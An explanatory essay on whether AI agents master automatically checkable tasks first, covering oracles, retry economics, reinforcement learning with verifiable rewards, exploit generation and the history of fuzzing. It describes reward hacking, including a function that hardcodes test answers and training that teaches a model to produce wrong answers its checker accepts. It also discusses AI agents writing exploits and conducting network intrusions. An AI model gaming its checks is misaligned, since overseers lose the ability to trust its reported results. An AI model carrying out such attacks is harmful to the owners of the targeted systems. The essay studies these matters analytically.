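# Do AI agents master automatically checkable tasks first? The evidence, and what it predicts about dangerous capabilities

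## The claim and the conditions it rests on

AI systems improve unevenly. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Andrej Karpathy (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI, described models that could restructure 100,000 lines of code or find unknown security flaws, yet might advise someone who wanted to wash a car to walk to the car wash because it was only 50 metres away. Many researchers, including Karpathy, attribute much of this unevenness to how easily results can be checked. They think AI becomes competent first at tasks where a computer program can check quickly, cheaply and as often as needed whether an attempt succeeded. This matters for safety as well as economics, because breaking into software can be checked this way and much office work cannot, so a dangerous ability could arrive before a broadly useful one.

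Suppose a programmer has to change a piece of software until it passes all its tests, and a manager has to decide which of several products the firm should launch. The programmer's tests are small programs that run the software on known inputs and compare its output with the right answers. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark for AI coding, consists of jobs like the programmer's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, each one comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, with tests that fail before the human programmer's fix and pass afterwards.

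An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and act on the results, can attack the programmer's problem by trying repeatedly. It edits the code, runs the tests and reads the result. If the edit failed, it restores the old files and starts again. The test suite is an automatic oracle, a program that decides without a human whether an attempt at a task succeeded. (Researchers also call it a verifier or a check.) The oracle is also cheap, because running it costs little compared with producing an attempt and takes only seconds or minutes. The task is resettable, because the agent can return to the same starting state after a failure without lasting harm. The agent is the proposer, which means it generates the attempts. Random mutation or a program that enumerates candidates could also be the proposer.

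The manager has no such help. Sales figures arrive months after the launch, when the firm has already spent the money and its rivals have seen the product. Even then, the directors may disagree about whether the choice was right, if one cares about profit and another about market share. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when people differ over which answers are correct, no checker that gives one fixed verdict per answer can be perfectly accurate, because any verdict on a disputed answer contradicts somebody.

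An oracle can help an AI system in two ways. In run-time search, the system uses the oracle during the task to check each attempt before trying again, and the model doesn't change. Fuzzing, an old method of testing a program by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for failures, is run-time search with a very simple proposer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers change the model by training it on its own attempts, using rewards from an automatic oracle. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and three tests compare its output for 0, 1 and 10 with the right values (0, 1 and 55). The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise.

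A function that looked up those three answers in a table and returned nonsense for every other number would also earn the 1. This is a false accept, a wrong attempt that the oracle passes. A model that learns to produce such functions is reward hacking, which means satisfying the oracle without doing the intended task. False accepts can also occur without reward hacking. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, looked at agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It found that code that worked correctly often could not be merged as it stood because of its test coverage, formatting or general quality. Passing such code is a false accept only if the task was to write code that a maintainer would merge, rather than just code that works.

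### Three versions of the conditions

The best-known statement of the claim comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). His "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to do it, in direct proportion, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei spells out "verifiable" as five properties:

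1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem.

A task doesn't need the last of these properties, since averaging many right-or-wrong verdicts also gives a graded score. Wei argues that the law holds because these properties allow training to take many steps, each carrying a lot of signal, which is when a neural network learns most.

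Wei's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The qualification "possible to solve" also makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can call any checkable task that AI fails at impossible. Wei does offer a testable version. He expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that has all five properties, and cites AlphaEvolve, Google's automated guess-and-check system, as the leading example so far.

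In *Verifiability* (2025), Karpathy reached a similar position from the history of computing. Around 1980, someone forecasting how computers would affect jobs would have asked whether a person could write down the procedure for a task, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, developers state an objective and let training search for a program that meets it, so the question is now whether a machine can score the result. In Karpathy's phrasing, older software automates what you can specify and the new kind automates what you can verify. His test is whether an AI can practise the task, which requires an environment that is resettable, efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (some automated process scores each attempt). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) draws the same contrast between specifying and verifying, but uses it to ask which tasks people can safely hand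 over, which depends on whether a human can check the finished work. A task might pass Karpathy's test and fail this one if an AI could practise it well against a flawed automated scorer.

An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone breach a system's security. After AI agents wrote more than 40 exploits for him in one experiment, the security researcher Sean Heelan asked in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) which tasks an organisation could scale simply by paying for more computation. He named two requirements. An agent must be able to search the space of solutions without human help, which takes suitable tools and enough basic ability to make sensible next moves. It must also be able to verify its solution quickly and accurately, again without human help. Exploits meet the second requirement unusually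 well. For example, if an exploit is meant to make a program open a command shell, which the program never does in normal operation, an automatic check tries to send a command through that shell and waits for a network connection in reply, which shows that the exploit worked.

Heelan also considers whether the agent can finish its search offline before acting, which neither Wei nor Karpathy does. Someone developing an exploit can fail repeatedly on a private copy of the target. An intruder moving between machines or smuggling data out of another organisation's network has to do some of the searching inside that network, where one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan thinks his experiments are less informative about this kind of work, but he does not think it is beyond AI.

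Wei, Karpathy and Heelan all require fast automatic checking and room for many attempts. For Wei and Karpathy, the attempts train the model. For Heelan, a finished model uses them to search for a solution at run time, so he alone requires some minimum ability at the start. Wei and Heelan also require the check to be accurate, while Karpathy asks only for some automated reward, though a noisy reward encourages reward hacking. They differ most on resets. A developer can build a simulated corporate network and reset it as often as training requires, so network intrusion can meet Karpathy's conditions. It fails Heelan's because the real network cannot be reset.

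Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post by Ryan Greenblatt about software engineering, turns this into a ranking. Tasks that the AI can check for itself as it works rank first, because they benefit both in training and at run time. Tasks that developers can score for training but that the AI cannot readily check on the job rank second, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check rank last. Greenblatt's impression is that the drop from first to second is much larger than the drop from second to last. If that is right, run-time search accounts for more of the advantage than Wei's law, which focuses on training, would suggest.

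### When checking is as hard as doing

Checking an answer can take less work than finding one, about as much, or far more, and Wei gives an example of each. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

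Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured the gap between answering and checking in web research by counting how often a model called its search tool. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find, the model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 calls to reach an answer and 18 to check one. On GAIA, an easier benchmark, another model needed 6.2 calls to answer and 5.8 to check. The type of task matters as well as its difficulty. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had language models judge one another's answers on nine benchmarks. Using these judgments to filter answers helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with questions of factual knowledge, where the judge needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver. The judges also tended to accept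 wrong answers that resembled their own, which makes a model a poor checker of closely related models.

John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), on the forum LessWrong, argues on theoretical grounds that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth objects that people forget this class includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can correctly decide whether every program halts.

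The example proves less than it seems to, because how hard a claim is to check depends partly on what the proposer supplies with it. The newsletter Computer Things notes that if the claim "this program halts" comes with the number of steps it takes, anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more practical objection in the comments under Wentworth's post. If a customer asks him for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, he can make one that is twelve inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can just send it back and ask for a taller one. Wentworth replied that this works only while nobody is trying to fool the customer. An adversary looks for cases that the check misses, and ruling out every possible trick is much harder than checking a typical case.

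Both are right about different situations, and training against an oracle is closer to Wentworth's. Training strengthens whatever earns the reward, including wrong answers that the check accepts. A check that works well on honest attempts can therefore fail once a model has trained against it for long enough, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

Their exchange also turned up an important asymmetry in security, where one working attack shows that software is insecure, but showing that it is secure means ruling out every attack. Zeng and colleagues give showing that software is secure as a case where checking can take far more work than writing the code. Christiano observed that someone can show a system is insecure by breaking in, even if nobody can follow their reasoning. An attacker can therefore easily check whether an attack succeeded, while a defender has no such test for whether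 the software is secure, though a defender looking for individual flaws can use the attacker's test.

### Making a check cheap

Wei observes that work done beforehand can make a task easier to check. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and with enough good test cases nobody has to read a program line by line to see whether it works. Once someone has written the key or the tests, checking each later attempt takes almost no effort. The programmer Simon Willison described a case from March 2026 in which Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, a 20-year-old piece of the company's software. Over around 120 automated experiments, the agent made it 53% faster on benchmarks. Willison thinks the effort would have been impossible without the 974 existing unit tests, which showed at once when a change had broken something.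 Agents can now do some of this preparation themselves. The large software projects in the Redwood Research post went well chiefly because the AI could write its own tests and then work against them for as long as its budget lasted.

People disagree about how far preparation can go. Karpathy has since said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, if a council of AI judges does the marking. Developers can train on such marks using rubric rewards, which an AI judge gives by scoring an answer against written criteria. This is fast and needs no human at the time of scoring, but the judge may share the writer's blind spots, which is the problem Lu and colleagues found. For the manager's product launch or Wei's diet, even a good rubric would score only how convincing the proposal looks, because the facts that would settle the matter do not exist yet.

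This flexibility could make the claim impossible to disprove, because researchers could call a task "checkable" only after AI has mastered it. To test the claim fairly, they have to settle how many resources the oracle requires, including those needed to prepare it, before they look at AI's performance.

### What would count as evidence

The general claim runs together three narrower ones, about level, pace and order, and they can come apart.

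The claim about level is that AI is better today at tasks with cheap oracles than at tasks of equal difficulty without them. Human working time is the usual measure of difficulty. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025): the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Greenblatt's rough estimate is that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas than on METR's own set of tasks. A gap like that fits the claim but does not establish it, because checkable tasks tend to have other advantages:

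- Commercial attention. Karpathy's own account is that models do best where a task is verifiable and "labs care". Chess shows how much the second part can matter. It is as checkable as a task can be, yet he attributes the jump in chess skill between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a large quantity of chess data that OpenAI had added to the training text.
- Documented knowledge. Thomas Ptacek, a veteran of exploit development, agrees in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that exploits either work or fail, but he gives as much weight to the fact that models have already absorbed the whole published catalogue of software flaws.
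- Divisibility. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that the longest of these projects went well mainly because they split into pieces that a large team could do with little knowledge of the whole.

The claim about level would fail if the gap disappeared among tasks matched for human completion time, training data and commercial value. It would also be in doubt if, on tasks it had never trained on, an agent succeeded just as often without the tests.

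The claim about pace is that AI also improves faster on tasks that are easy to check automatically. Evidence about current skill levels cannot settle this, because a large gap today could be old and closing. The claim depends mainly on transfer, meaning how far skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to the rest. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that substantial transfer was already happening. His remaining doubts concerned tasks such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Greenblatt finds that judgment and taste, which are hard to score, improve substantially more slowly than the general ability to work as an agent. If time horizons on hard-to-check work doubled as often as those on checkable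 work, the claim about pace would be false, even if AI remained better at checkable work.

The claim about order is that some dangerous capabilities will therefore arrive before economically broad capability. A dangerous capability is one that could enable large-scale harm, such as autonomous cyberattack or help with biological weapons. Economically broad capability is the ability to do most paid remote work at professional quality, across occupations. This claim requires more conditions than the other two. The harmful ability has to consist largely of steps that are easy to check automatically, most paid work has to lack such checks, and transfer from checkable to uncheckable tasks has to be slow enough for the harmful ability to arrive first. Writing exploits meets the first condition, but carrying an intrusion through to the end may not. Heelan compares it to the work of the engineers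 who keep large computer systems running, where one bad command can also do permanent damage. He suggests watching for companies that sell agents able to take over that job entirely. If autonomous attacks became practical only once such agents were also doing ordinary office and engineering work, the predicted order would not have appeared. And if AI gave decisive help with biological weapons before it could attack computer networks on its own, something other than ease of checking would be determining the order, because confirming that a biological weapon design works takes a laboratory and a lot of time.

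## Theory: how a cheap check turns computing power into competence

Suppose an AI agent solves a particular programming problem on only 2% of its attempts. A user who runs it once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. But if an automatic check can reliably recognize a correct answer, and the agent can start afresh after each failure, it can keep trying until an attempt passes. Its success rate then depends mostly on how much computation the user will pay for.

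### The price of a verified success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% for 10 attempts, 64% for 50, 87% for 100 and 98% for 200.

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. The user pays for every attempt and every check, so a verified success costs (attempt + check)/p on average. With p at 2% and attempts at $1 each, a verified success costs about $50 if a check costs one cent. If an expert has to check each attempt for $50, it costs $2,550, of which $2,500 goes to the expert.

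Cheaper computing widens this gap in relative terms. If the price of an attempt falls from $1 to 10 cents, the cost of a success falls to $5.50 with the one-cent check, but only to $2,505 with the human check. Falling hardware prices and bigger budgets therefore help a lot on tasks with cheap checks and hardly at all on tasks where a person has to inspect every attempt.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt each of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, 250 times. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the issues, and 56% were solved at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Retrying could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt per issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o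 solved 24% for $39. But these results depend on already having a good oracle. The benchmark's own tests checked the attempts, and a programmer with a new bug doesn't have such tests because they come from the finished fix.

If every issue had been equally hard, as the simple formula assumes, 250 attempts at 15.9% would have solved practically all of them, not 56%. Real problems differ in p, and retrying does little for those where p is close to zero. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a similar example from competition mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem 27% of the time, which would imply 96% after ten tries if all problems were equally hard. The measured solve rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

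On a single problem where each attempt has a p = 2% chance of success, every 34 further attempts halve the chance of still having no solution. Progress is much slower across a collection with many very hard problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that success on the collection follows a power law in the number of attempts exactly when the distribution of p across problems follows a power law near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a version in which the unsolved share after k attempts shrinks roughly as k^(−α), where α is smaller the more very hard problems there are. With α = 0.3, for example, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts.

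### When the oracle accepts wrong answers

The argument so far assumes a perfect oracle. Suppose instead that the oracle accepts every correct attempt but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If p = 2%, then out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct and 980 are wrong. With f = 1%, the oracle also accepts about 10 wrong attempts, so 67% of the accepted attempts are correct. With f = 10%, it accepts 98 wrong attempts, and the share falls to 17%. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is p/(p + f(1 − p)).

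More computation cannot raise the share of accepted attempts that are correct. Iyengar proves that if an agent submits one of its accepted attempts at random, its chance of being right equals this share multiplied by the chance that the oracle has accepted anything. With p = 2% and f = 1%, the agent is right 52% of the time after 50 attempts and 67% after 200, and further attempts leave it at 67%. With a perfect oracle, it would be right 98% of the time after 200 attempts. Rejecting correct attempts does less damage, because if the oracle never accepts a wrong attempt, the agent only has to make more attempts.

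Weak models need better oracles than strong ones because their p is lower. With f = 10%, 91% of accepted attempts are correct for an agent that succeeds half the time, compared with 17% for the agent that succeeds 2% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, by running programs that had passed each task's original tests against much larger hidden test suites. Programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they retried. In one typical failure, a program meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into integers, which the original tests missed because they contained only integers.

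Stroebl and his co-authors also considered a penalty for accepting wrong code. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct answer, the best policy for all four models they examined was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computation was free. Agents solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts. The remaining tasks have a low p, so an attempt that finally passes is quite likely to be wrong.

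Iyengar's measurements are compatible with this, although they seem at first to contradict it. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. But a strong model also makes fewer mistakes. If the weak model solved 10% of tasks and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. So as models improve, a user sees fewer mistakes overall, even though a fixed test suite catches a smaller share of them.

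A second check can catch wrong attempts that the first accepts, but it helps less when the two make the same mistakes, and real checks are rarely independent. Two independent checks that each accept 10% of wrong attempts would together accept only 1%, lifting the agent at p = 2% from 17% correct to 67%. But when Iyengar had eight AI judges mark answers to competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls helped by 4.8 percentage points when the model had 64 candidate answers.

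Without an oracle, an agent can generate many answers and pick the most common one, or let another model score them. Brown and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After 10,000 attempts per problem, the model had produced a correct answer at least once for 98.4% of the problems, but the selection methods got at best 41.4% right, up from 40.5% after 100 attempts. Voting cannot pick out a correct answer that appears once among thousands of identical wrong ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that most real uses of AI lack an oracle, since few fields have anything like a proof checker, a test suite or an answer key, and even a test suite can pass wrong answers. Exploits are unusual because a check like Heelan's almost never passes a failed one, so f is close to zero and a search can succeed even when p is very small.

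### Long tasks

Most valuable work takes many steps, and checking has a larger effect when there are more of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simple model in which an agent gets each step right with probability r and any error ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of t steps with probability r^t. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

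If an oracle checks each step and the agent can retry a wrong step once, a step fails only when both tries fail. That happens once in 10,000 steps, so the agent completes all 100 steps 99% of the time. The length of task it can finish half the time rises from 69 steps to about 6,900. For an agent that gets 90% of steps right, that length rises only from about 7 steps to 69. Step-by-step checking therefore extends task length most for agents that are already reliable.

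The check has to come during the task for this to work. If only the final result can be checked, the agent has to repeat the whole task after any mistake. On average, a 100-step task then takes fewer than three full runs, but a 1,000-step task takes about 23,000. If the agent can check each step and retry it once, a single run of 1,000 steps succeeds 90% of the time.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. The system gave each move to a separate agent call and asked repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes. It had no answer key for the moves, but voting worked because the most common answer to such a small question was reliably the right one. Splitting up the task is not always enough. On another puzzle, Checkers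 Jumping, *LEAD* (2026) reports that strict splitting failed beyond size 11, while a method designed to let the model recover from errors got OpenAI's o4-mini to size 13.

Treating r as constant is only an approximation. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers also planted errors in the record of earlier turns and found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason in writing before answering did not.

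On whole tasks, however, the chance of failure probably falls as an agent proceeds, according to Toby Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. His earlier paper, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), found that METR's results on research-engineering tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need. If the chance falls instead, agents do better on tasks beyond their 50% time horizon than the constant rate implies. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, because the agents that get far into a long task tend to be those that found it easy. Either way, the 37% figure illustrates how errors accumulate and is not a forecast for any real agent.

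### When failure cannot be undone

Retrying also requires that a failed attempt not end the search. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of ending it for good, because a defender notices the intruder or the agent deletes a database with no backup. The searcher with p = 2% then eventually succeeds with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29%. The search lasts about 14 attempts on average, and paying for a thousand more would not raise that probability.

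The same formula applies to false accepts. An oracle that passed 5% of wrong attempts would also limit this searcher to a 29% success rate, because a false accept ends the search with a wrong answer. In both cases the agent must succeed before a mistake stops it, and a small p leaves many chances for that mistake to happen first. An agent that succeeded on half its attempts, under the same 5% risk, would end the search with a success 95% of the time.

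This quantifies the distinction Heelan draws between offline and live search. An exploit developer working offline can succeed with a tiny p, but an intruder working live needs a high p or a way to make mistakes harmless.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they can be undone. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing. Others can't be exactly reversed but can be acceptably remedied, and others have no remedy or only one that is too burdensome. The agent's memory never prevents an action from being undone, because a developer can always cut it back to an earlier point.

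Engineers are making some previously irreversible tasks reversible. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's files, running processes and the remote services it has affected, and can restore them all to an earlier state, even where the remote service offers no way to do so. It can also start several separate attempts from the same state. *AgentRewind* (2026) adds a memory of what went wrong, which the agent keeps when it returns to an earlier state. The attempts are then no longer independent. If the agent learns from each failure, p rises with each attempt, and the formula for independent attempts underestimates the chance of success.

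These tools make much office and engineering work more like programming. They can restore a customer database, but they can't erase people's memories, so a customer will still remember an email and a defender will still remember an alarm.

### What an oracle can teach

Run-time search leaves the model unchanged, so every new problem requires another search and a working oracle. That isn't always a drawback. Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve as "overfitting" to a single problem, which would be a fault in ordinary machine learning but is fine when the problem is unsolved and valuable, because the method doesn't need to work on anything else.

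In training, developers use the oracle to raise p itself. They pay once, and the improved model can then attempt similar tasks in places where there is no oracle. Suppose that training lifts p from 2% to 20%. Every limit described so far then loosens:

| | p = 2% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a verified success, $1 attempts and one-cent checks | $50.50 | $5.05 |
| Cost of a verified success, $1 attempts and $50 checks | $2,550 | $255 |
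| Correct share of accepted attempts, 1% false accepts | 67% | 96% |
| Eventual success, 5% of failures ending the search | 29% | 83% |

The last row matters most for tasks such as network intrusion, where only the training copy can be reset. How much the practice helps depends on how closely the simulation resembles the target, since a 20% success rate in the simulator may not hold outside it.

If an agent passes a task with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries at most H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information per attempt. One bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. The limit is 1 bit at p = 50%, when the result is hardest to predict. It falls to 0.08 bits at p = 1%, because nearly every attempt fails as expected, and to zero at p = 0. At p = 1%, seeing a correct answer could carry up to 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as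 the reward.

Long tasks make this worse because the agent does more work for each verdict. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares this kind of training with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. He estimates that pre-training provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of its course. Training on long chains of reasoning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and on tasks that take a person over an hour, perhaps less than 1 bit per million. Ord calls these figures upper limits and adds that some bits are worth much more than others. His best guess is that, with so little information, models become very good at the tasks they train on but improve less elsewhere.

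*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) objects that reinforcement learning on language models is quick in practice, often taking a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps. Even ten steps can produce strong gains. The post's explanation is that all of these few bits concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to it. This convincingly answers the claim that the method must be slow. It also supports Ord's guess about breadth, because a signal aimed only at the rewarded task should do little to improve a model at others. If both the explanation and Ord's guess are right, training against oracles should widen the gap between tasks that have them and tasks that don't.

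According to the post, the method also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested a case where the model never does. They asked a small model to find a path through a graph with ten branches, each ten points long. It never produced a correct answer, so it earned no reward and the updates to the model were zero. Three methods designed for rare rewards did no better than the standard one. All four worked on a smaller graph that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

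Mixing in easier graphs with five branches of five points each did work, and the model then learned to solve the large ones too. Graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and stop. Graphs with branches only two points long didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. The oracle was the same throughout, but the training succeeded only when the easier tasks taught a skill that carried over to the hard one.

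It is hard to tell a p of zero from a very small one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a run of failures doesn't prove that success is impossible, and that results from repeated attempts neither predict nor limit what a model can do after training. A hundred straight failures are compatible with a p of up to about 3%. For training, though, a tiny p is almost as bad as zero, because at one success in 10,000, a batch of 64 attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time.

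False accepts during training change the model itself. If 2% of attempts are correct (p) and the checker accepts 10% of wrong ones (f), 83% of rewarded attempts are wrong, so training mostly reinforces mistakes, and a model can learn to produce them on purpose (reward hacking). In run-time search, the same checker would mislead the user but leave the model unchanged.

### An oracle needs a competent proposer

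Password guessing shows how little an oracle can help by itself. Someone who has stolen a password file can test guesses privately, with a check that is fast, perfectly accurate and takes little computation, and failed guesses have no consequences. Yet at a billion guesses a second, finding a random password of 12 letters and digits would take about 50,000 years on average. The oracle meets every condition, but the task is still infeasible because a wrong guess doesn't help to choose the next one.

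Brown and colleagues saw a milder version of this with Pythia, a family of older language models. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. On the same problems and tests, Gemma-2B, which is smaller than the largest Pythia model, went from solving 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code.

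Run-time search and training therefore both require that the proposer has a real chance of success and that false accepts are rarer than successes. Once f equals p, about half of all accepted attempts are wrong. The other conditions are easier to trade against one another. A resource-intensive check increases the resources needed for each success but doesn't make success impossible. A task that cannot be reset is still feasible for an agent that rarely fails or has practised on a good copy. Checks on intermediate steps matter little for short tasks, but in a task of a thousand steps, the agent may never finish without them.

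An oracle that can check many attempts therefore helps most with tasks that a model can do occasionally. Over 100 attempts, an agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that starts at 90% can gain only 10 points, and one that starts at 0.01% reaches only 1%. On any particular short task, the advantage of an oracle should grow as models begin to succeed occasionally and shrink as they become reliable. A persistent advantage would have to come from longer and harder tasks, or from training.

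How competent the proposer must be depends on the price of an attempt. If an agent costs $1 per attempt, its success rate p must be a few percent for the search to be affordable. A program that makes a million attempts for a dollar needs only one success in a million, which it can achieve without any understanding of the task.

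## History: fuzzing and automatic exploitation before language models

Fuzzing is this kind of search. A fuzzer generates inputs and automatically checks whether they crash the program under test. That check was easy to run from the start, but the methods for generating inputs stayed weak for decades, so the history of fuzzing shows how much a search can find with weak proposals when it has a good automatic check.

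Dennis Ritchie, one of the inventors of the Unix operating system, once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the system's directory of basic commands, and many of them crashed. His colleague Douglas McIlroy, in a message that McVoy (2022) quoted on a Unix history mailing list, recalled that nobody was surprised or moved to fix the programs.

Barton Miller, a computer scientist, made the exercise systematic. He got the idea one stormy night, when rain on a phone line added stray characters to what a member of his group was typing from home and crashed ordinary programs. Miller gave the problem to a graduate class in autumn 1988, and the University of Wisconsin still keeps the assignment online. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1990), which followed, tested 88 programs, including text editors, compilers and the mail program, on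 seven versions of Unix (though only one program on the seventh).

Their generator produced streams of random characters, mostly between 1,000 and 100,000 bytes long. A script ran each program on these streams and checked for the file that Unix saves when a program crashes. Programs that got stuck also counted as failures. On the six systems with fuller tests, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. On IBM's AIX, 12 of 49 programs failed even though the system had gone through commercial product testing. Two programs crashed because of an unsafe input function that the 1988 Internet worm had used to get into computers, so the test could find flaws that mattered for security without requiring any knowledge of security.

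Miller and his co-authors described their standard as a "coarse notion of correctness". A program that printed nonsense and then ended normally passed.

Fuzzing kept finding failures in later studies. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the study in 1995 and found that reliability had improved but failure rates were still significant. They could not crash any of the network services they tried. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) reports a rerun some 30 years after the original, in which 9 of 74 programs failed on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS. These rates were somewhat higher than in the reruns of 1995, 2000 and 2006.

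### Why a crash is easy to check

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on oracles, which are ways to tell a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. They class the crash check as an implicit oracle, which applies to nearly all programs and needs neither a specification nor any knowledge of what the program is for.

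Checking a tax calculator's answer for a random income requires knowing the right tax, but checking that the calculator doesn't crash requires no knowledge of tax. The calculator also shouldn't crash on any input, so even a string of gibberish is a valid test. Barr and colleagues say this is why fuzzing works.

Only 76 of the 694 publications were about implicit oracles. Another 562 were about building an oracle from a formal specification or other material, such as an earlier version of the program, and 56 were about coping without one. In most industrial testing, a person has to judge the output. Machine-generated tests can make that job slower, because it is harder to work out what a program should do with a nonsensical input than with a realistic one.

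Barr and colleagues saw the oracle, the means of judging whether a program's output is right, as the bottleneck in automated testing. Researchers had made many advances in generating inputs over nearly four decades, but none of this work gave testers a way to make that judgment. Crashes were the exception because they could be detected with almost no effort, so progress there depended on finding inputs that caused them.

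### Improving the search

Random input rarely gets far into a program. Suppose a program rejects every file that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte code. Random bytes match the code about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and the failures don't show which attempts were closer.

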